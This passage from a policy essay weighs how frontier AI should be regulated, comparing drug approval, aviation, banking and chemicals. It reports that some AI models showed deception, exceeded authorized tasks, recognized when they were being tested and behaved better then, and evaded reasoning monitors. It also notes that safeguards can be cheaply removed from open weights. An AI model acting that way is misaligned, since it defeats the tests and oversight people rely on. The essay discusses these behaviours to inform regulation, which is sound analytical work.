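Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, that crossing it should trigger testing, and that the results should determine what happens next. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits that description better than the state laws, whose fixed threshold excludes every model below it.

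### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed a different trigger for regulation in a 2025 Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would regulate companies based on their spending on AI research and development, much as bank regulators impose extra rules on the largest banks. Spending reflects all of a developer's work to make its systems more capable, including work that a count of training operations misses.

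The dangers of advanced AI don't all come from a single released model. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, change its models every few weeks, or fail to protect its research from thieves. A rule on the company's security and safety practices still applies in all these cases.

Laws that apply only above a spending threshold have gaps too, since a small company could cheaply distill a dangerous model and stay far below the threshold. The best reply is that dangerous abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most, so regulating those companies gives governments some warning.

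Spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which companies these laws should cover. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and escape the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, but the bill also requires $50 million in revenue. Congress could drop the revenue condition without burdening small firms, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI isn't small.

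### The case for regulating only uses

Opponents of frontier laws also argue for parity. They say AI is a general-purpose tool, like electricity, and governments should regulate what people do with it. An essay from CEPA, a policy institute, argues that regulators waited until steam engines posed specific dangers and then addressed those, for example with rail safety rules. It argues for a surveillance law rather than an AI law, because people should have the same protection whether a clerk or a program searches the database. This reasoning is persuasive for surveillance, and applying it in Colorado would also have closed the gap in that state's law, which ignores decisions made by people.

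The history of steam supports the argument less than CEPA suggests. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later the state adopted rules for building boilers, and other states followed. A boiler could explode in a factory, a laundry or a school, so it made sense to regulate the boiler itself. CEPA is right that lawmakers waited until the danger was visible, but they then regulated the general-purpose machine.

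Arbel and colleagues, who are law professors, want to regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage. They argue that AI differs from earlier inventions because developers don't program its abilities directly and can be surprised by them, nobody fully understands how the models work inside, and anyone with a copy can make more at little cost. Models also increasingly act on their own, and developers can't reliably ensure that the models pursue their goals within human values. Because the benefits and harms are both uncertain, the professors favor precaution.

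The main reply is that precaution can also harm people. CEPA points out that human decisions are far from perfect, so a law that delays a better AI system can lead to deaths and prolong discrimination. Precaution also doesn't suit every harm on the professors' list, which runs from biased decisions and fraud to the loss of human control. A biased hiring program causes harm when an employer uses it, and a discrimination law can deal with the employer and the vendor.

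Weapons are a harder case for use-based law. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The developer, however, can make the model refuse to help. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then regulate whoever is best placed to prevent it. They also warn that rules aimed further up the supply chain are blunter, because a model that refuses every question about viruses is less useful to vaccine researchers. Rules on uses also don't address a model that escapes its developer's control, since no customer has misused it.

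### What a drug trial or an aircraft certificate measures

The opposite parity argument starts from drugs and aircraft, which need independent approval before sale. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, use aviation, drug monitoring and financial auditing to argue that AI developers shouldn't be the only ones evaluating their own systems. They write that aviation doesn't let manufacturers certify their own aircraft. In practice, the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees. It did so with Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. So the aviation precedent supports outside checking, but also shows how that checking can weaken.

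At first, neither industry needed approval for its products. In 1937 an American company sold a raspberry-flavored medicine made by dissolving the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture, and the FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir," which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, and that requirement later kept thalidomide off the American market.

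Aviation companies, by contrast, asked for regulation. In the early 1920s crashes were frightening away passengers, investors and insurers, and the industry lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which set up federal licensing of pilots and aircraft. Some AI developers have made similar requests. OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A developer might want licensing to win public trust, as the aviation companies did, or to keep out competitors.

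These histories give some support to waiting for evidence of harm. But Congress could act quickly in 1938 partly because the remedy was obvious, since feeding the solvent to a few animals would have shown that it was poisonous. Waiting is also a much worse policy if the first accident could kill far more than 100 people.

No test of a frontier model is as simple as a drug trial. A drug trial compares patients who receive a fixed dose of a fixed substance for a particular condition with similar patients who don't. The FDA can then approve the drug for that use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer may update it within weeks.

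Even a good drug trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a dangerous reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, because a harm that common would escape the trial about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same is true of a model that safely handles 3,000 test requests. If its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and people send it a billion requests a day, it will fail about a million times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers keep rewording a request until the model fails.

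Aircraft engineers can make stronger predictions than AI developers because they understand how aircraft break. They test a wing at 150% of the greatest load they expect in service, and they must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. The aircraft's certificate also limits its speed, weight and altitude. Nobody knows how to write similar limits for a model that can attempt almost any task people do on a computer.

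Some narrower tests do carry over. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps toward a weapon and how long its protections hold up against skilled attackers, and they can check whether an intruder could steal the model. The FAA also certifies a manufacturer's production system and keeps inspecting it after approving the design. That may be the best part of aviation law to copy, because a company's safety practices change more slowly than its models.

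The FRONTIER Act would instead use a test similar to the one for new drugs. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a company has reduced the risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA can compare a drug's benefits and side effects in the same patients, but a verifier would have to weigh all the good a general-purpose model might do against the small chance of a disaster, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

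### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditing is more practical than approval in the near term. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies get less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers or the makers of consumer products. They want auditors to examine the whole company and findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet reach the highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

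Auditors usually depend on the companies that pay them, a problem financial regulators know well. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says a private market for independent checks doesn't exist yet, so the government has to do the checks first.

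Developers have given some outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

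METR's staff have one advantage over bank examiners, who normally have to keep their findings secret. But examiners get their access from the law. Once a bank has its charter, it can't choose which agency examines it or send the examiners away after a critical report, and the agency can order it to change. An AI company chooses its evaluators, negotiates the terms and can decline to renew them, and the evaluators can't stop a release. A company can also refuse evaluators altogether, and the least careful developers have the most reason to do so.

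## Which features of advanced AI call for different rules

Defenders of frontier laws usually cite one of six features to argue that the most capable models differ from ordinary products. One model serves many sectors, its behavior comes from training, it improves quickly, it can help attackers, its developer may be unable to recall it, and it could cause more harm than its developer can pay for. Each feature supports a different rule, so a feature that justifies requiring incident reports may not justify requiring a license.

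### One model in every sector

A hospital, a bank and a water utility can all use the same AI model while answering to different regulators. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

Suppose an update makes a model drop minus signs when it copies long tables, and ten regulators together receive 40 reports of the resulting errors each month. Each regulator sees about four, among hundreds of ordinary software faults, and has little reason to suspect the model. An office that received all 40 reports would find the pattern much sooner.

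Chemicals posed a similar problem fifty years ago. Manufacturers used PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, in electrical transformers, paint and carbonless copy paper, while separate laws dealt with food, workplaces and rivers. In 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA demand information and tests on a chemical whatever its use. But the act left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market, and the agency required tests on only about 200 of them in the first three decades. Before requiring tests, the agency had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without them. Congress loosened that condition in 2016.

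Because the same AI model can be used in many industries, there is a case for requiring developers to report serious faults to one office, which would pass the reports on to the relevant regulators. Developers could also have to tell business customers which version of a model they are using and what has changed. Both duties should apply even without evidence that the model is dangerous, since the reports are meant to provide that evidence.

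The best objection is that a technology isn't hazardous just because it is used in many sectors. Steel and spreadsheets are in every sector too, and few people would want a regulator for spreadsheets. That is a good reason to leave decisions about medicine, lending and water with the agencies that understand them, but it isn't a reason against pooling the reports.

### Behavior that nobody wrote

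Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but AI developers usually can't do the same with a model, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody chooses the resulting behavior in detail, so developers learn much of what the model does by testing it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

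OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the model's system card, or safety report. OpenAI's testers found more signs than before that the model knew when they were evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning for signs of trouble.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems from different developers typically recognize when they are being tested, and they behave better when they do. METR is considering simulations realistic enough to pass for ordinary work, but its staff don't know whether they can build them.

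Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognized the laboratory test, though in that case engineers had written the software to do it. Europe responded by adding tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to keep measuring a model after release, using samples of real work while protecting users' privacy. The FDA approves medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, but this is a weaker precedent for doing the same with AI models than it seems, because a patient's liver doesn't recognize a clinical trial and behave differently during it.

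*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators can't observe a model's abilities directly, so they rely on published scores, incident reports and the press. Clinical trials and aviation deal with similar gaps in information through compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. Dave and colleagues also simulated a market of AI developers and found that keeping tests secret narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. This result is only suggestive because the market was simulated, and secrecy wouldn't stop a model from recognizing that it was being tested.

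This feature supports a duty to publish test results, including how often a model seemed to recognize a test, and a right for outside testers to examine models closely, which they often can't do now. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied on the same kind of remote access that customers have, plus information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

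OpenAI's decision is also the best evidence against a new duty, since the company caught the problem and held back its product although no law required it to. But OpenAI set the standard that the model failed, and a developer with a lower standard could have released the same model without telling anyone. A disclosure rule would let customers and regulators compare developers' standards without requiring the government to decide which models pass. A government pass would be hard to trust as long as models can recognize tests.

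### Five doublings in one rulemaking

METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon," the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold while an agency spent 18 months writing a rule. When METR introduced the metric, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the doubling time at about seven months, which would have meant about a sixfold increase over the same period.

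The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued through an 18-month rulemaking, the horizon would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The metric doesn't measure whether a model could replace an employee for months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method METR used before this year's update. METR paid skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. Models then tried each task six times, and METR fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed. A model's horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

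The figure describes how hard a task is, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed had no background knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires.

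Performance on ordinary work is much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the chart implied that the best models in September could complete tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Naam also found that the internal figure was growing much more slowly than the chart would predict. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, so the true gap could be smaller.

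OpenAI's figures are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run its models. In METR's update, staff asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

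The trend looks more reliable than any single point on it. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Short-term forecasting is hard even for an expert, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the estimate for the newest model had jumped from about five hours to about twelve, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours came from a different set of tasks but was close to the original guess.

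Rapid progress matters most for rules that contain a technical number or name a particular test. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations or a list of approved tests needs updating as AI improves, while a law against hiring discrimination or a duty to report incidents within 72 hours does not. Tests are also getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

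Flu vaccines show how a regulator can keep up with a product that changes often. The virus changes every year, so the FDA licenses a vaccine and the process for making it, then lets the manufacturer change the strain each season without repeating the large trials. A law on frontier AI could similarly set out its aims and developers' duties, and let officials change the thresholds and tests every few months, each of which would have an expiry date.

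Fast change is also a reason to write fewer rules. If a 2026 law will misjudge the technology of 2028, legislators might do better to wait, as the International Center for Law & Economics argues. This argument is strong against detailed technical standards but weak against reporting duties, which go out of date slowly and give legislators the information they are waiting for.

### A signature scheme broken in 60 hours

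A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company had not released to the public, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that made it easier to attack.

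The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

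An attack on the cryptographic method HAWK, found with the help of AI in 60 hours of work, harmed nobody because nobody was using HAWK. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. Leiden University, which employs some of the designers, treats it as a useful finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a competition that exists to expose weak methods before anyone relies on them. If a thief had found a comparable flaw with the same amount of work in a method that banks already use, the result would have been a disaster. Anthropic writes that researchers still need to decide how to respond if a model finds an attack with immediate effects.

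The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored about twice as high as expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons. But a high test score does not show that a model helps beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt laboratory tasks like those used to build a virus, with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain.

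The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit. The results suggest that the 2025 models, now well over a year old, didn't enable beginners to build viruses. The trial would have to be repeated to show whether the same is true of today's models.

Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, has a similar double use because it is also an ingredient in methamphetamine. Since 2006, American shops have had to keep it behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and record each sale, but people with colds can still get it. The equivalent for AI is to measure how much a model helps a novice cause harm, test whether its refusals hold up against skilled attackers, and check who is asking before unlocking its most dangerous abilities for legitimate researchers. Developers could also be required to report a serious flaw to the people who can fix it before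 making it public.

The main objection is that the best place to stop an attack may come after the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and that check works whichever model the customer used, if any. Governments should require this screening regardless of how they regulate models. But it can't stop an attack on software, which needs no physical ingredient or supplier. Safeguards on the model matter more there, but they also hinder security researchers who use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

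### No recall

A developer can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, it can no longer do so, because every downloaded copy keeps working. Anyone with a copy can also remove its protections, as the MIT researchers did for about $200.

Copies also share the same faults. In 1970 more than 80% of American corn carried the same inherited trait, which seed companies used because it made hybrids cheaper to produce, but which also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus that destroyed about 15% of the crop that year. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair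 many of the machines by hand. Data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid together because their equipment reacted to the same event in nearly the same way.

Human errors usually vary more than errors made by copies of the same AI model. If one bank clerk misreads a form, another will probably read it correctly, but every copy of a model may misread it the same way on the same day.

These two problems need different rules. Shared failure calls for the precautions engineers take with any single supplier. Hospitals and utilities should be able to run without the model, and the developer should keep the previous version ready and warn customers quickly about serious faults. Irreversible release calls for testing before publication, including tests of what the model will do once someone has removed its protections. A duty that applies only after release would come too late, because the developer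 cannot recall a published model.

Open weights also have large benefits that a broad rule would sacrifice. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can study it in ways they can't study a closed one. Having many models in use makes a shared failure less likely. An American rule would also cover only some open models, because the strongest are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models. Holding back an American model might therefore delay access to its abilities by months. That could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix the software that the model can attack.

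### Harm that nobody could pay for

As the reactor example showed, a company that can lose no more than its own assets has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than those assets. This is less of a concern for many of the harms AI developers could cause, because the developers are now enormously valuable. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), far more than the owner of any American reactor.

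Anthropic's value would not cover the damage in the worst cases. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, nearly eight times that value. The company also could not pay victims out of its share price, which would collapse after an accident on that scale.

The argument about unpayable harm applies even more strongly to small developers, which could not pay for even a moderate disaster. Yet the state frontier laws exempt small companies from their main duties. The exemption makes sense as a way to spare them paperwork, but the argument favors covering them.

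Nuclear power, large dams and giant banks share this feature, and governments supervise all of them before anything goes wrong. It is also a reason to impose safety duties on AI companies in advance, and perhaps to make them buy insurance, which would give insurers their own financial reason to inspect them. The objection is that nobody has records from which to estimate the chance of an AI disaster, so regulators can't tell which precautions are worth their cost and insurers can't set sensible premiums.

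### Research that speeds itself up

AI that does AI research is the least familiar source of very large harm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

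METR's staff spent time inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research there, and concluded that it may be about doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its separate review of Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

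AI progress could double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If each round of gains is 80% as large as the last, the gains go from 100 to 80 to 64 and fade. If each is 120% as large, they go from 100 to 120 to 144 and progress accelerates. Davidson now thinks the first step in the loop is much stronger than he previously thought, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the second. He calls runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

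Very few industries improve themselves in this way, but some have posed dangers inside the laboratory. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. The next year, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, long before anyone had a product to sell. Automated AI research also needs rules that apply to what a company does internally. California already requires its largest AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A narrow addition would be to require regular figures on how much research AI systems do, how much of it people review, and how quickly the models are improving.

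Companies will object that such figures are trade secrets, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that the company takes this concern seriously. A government agency could receive the figures in confidence, as bank examiners receive a bank's loan files. Naam's article makes the case for going further and having companies publish what the public needs to judge how fast AI is advancing. Such figures would also help settle his argument with the forecasters he criticizes.

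### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The most developed argument against special treatment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way electricity and the internet are, so it can still have enormous effects, but they reject the idea that it resembles a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that new abilities change society only as people and organizations learn to use them, and that this learning is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

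They also think that many defenses belong outside the model. A marketer and a thief may request the same persuasive email, so the text can't be used to distinguish them. Email filters, bank checks and browser warnings can use the context, and they work against fraud from any source. In their view, limiting powerful models to a few companies could make matters worse, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

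Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected defense. They take automated research seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

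Slow adoption weakens the argument from pace more than any other. Hospitals don't change 32 times faster when a model's time horizon becomes 32 times longer, so regulators have more time to write rules about the use of AI than METR's chart suggests. But adoption may not be slow everywhere. Pendleton and colleagues see infrastructure operators adopting AI faster than they can secure it.

But slow adoption gives little protection against an attacker. A hospital needs years of trials, training and approvals before it relies on a new tool, while a criminal can start using it as soon as he has a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers meet bottlenecks too, and the laboratory trial supports them, because beginners with AI still had to handle cells and equipment. But software attacks have far fewer physical bottlenecks. The HAWK attack didn't require a laboratory, and no organization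 had to change its habits.

| Feature | What remains if adoption is slow | Strongest duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One model in every sector | Little at first, more as use spreads | Reporting faults to one office |
| Trained behavior | All of it | Published tests, outside access, monitoring after release |
| Pace | Only the effect on technical thresholds and tests | Thresholds that officials can update quickly |
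| Misuse at scale | Most of it for software, less for biology | Tests of safeguards, early warning of flaws |
| No recall, shared failure | All of the first, little of the second at first | Testing before publication of weights |
| Unpayable harm, automated research | The principle, but the probability is unknown | Advance safety duties, reports on internal research |

Resilience and these duties also support each other. A water utility can't prepare for a fault that nobody reported, and a software company can't repair a flaw it hasn't heard about. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor transparency and incident reporting. They disagree most sharply with supporters of frontier laws over whether governments should ever stop a developer from releasing a model.

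### Where approval might be justified

Advance approval makes most sense when nobody can reverse the harm or pay for it, so only the last two features can support it on their own. It also requires a test good enough to base a decision on, which trained behavior and pace both make difficult. A regulator might approve a model that had behaved well only because it recognized the test. The horizon would double five times during an 18-month review, although a 30-day review would be much less of a problem, since the horizon grows by only about a fifth in that time.

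These conditions rule out a general license for frontier models for now, but they leave room for a much narrower requirement. If testing before release showed that a model gives novices substantial help toward a weapon that could kill thousands, its developer could need approval to publish the weights. The regulator would then only have to decide whether anyone could cheaply restore that help after the developer had removed it, rather than weigh all the benefits of a general-purpose model against all its dangers, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would. In the meantime, the developer could still offer the model on its own computers, where it could watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary.

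The requirement's weakness is that it depends on the first test. The test could miss an ability the model has, or a user could draw the ability out later with better tools. A foreign developer could also publish a similar model a few months afterwards. Approval would therefore reduce the danger without removing it, and screening DNA orders would still be necessary.

The evidence doesn't yet support requiring permission for automated research. METR and OpenAI both report that people still direct the work, and researchers disagree about whether a loop of AI improving AI would accelerate. But a government that wanted to require permission later would need to know when AI had begun to do most of the research without human review. Only a few companies could provide that information, and no federal law now requires them to.
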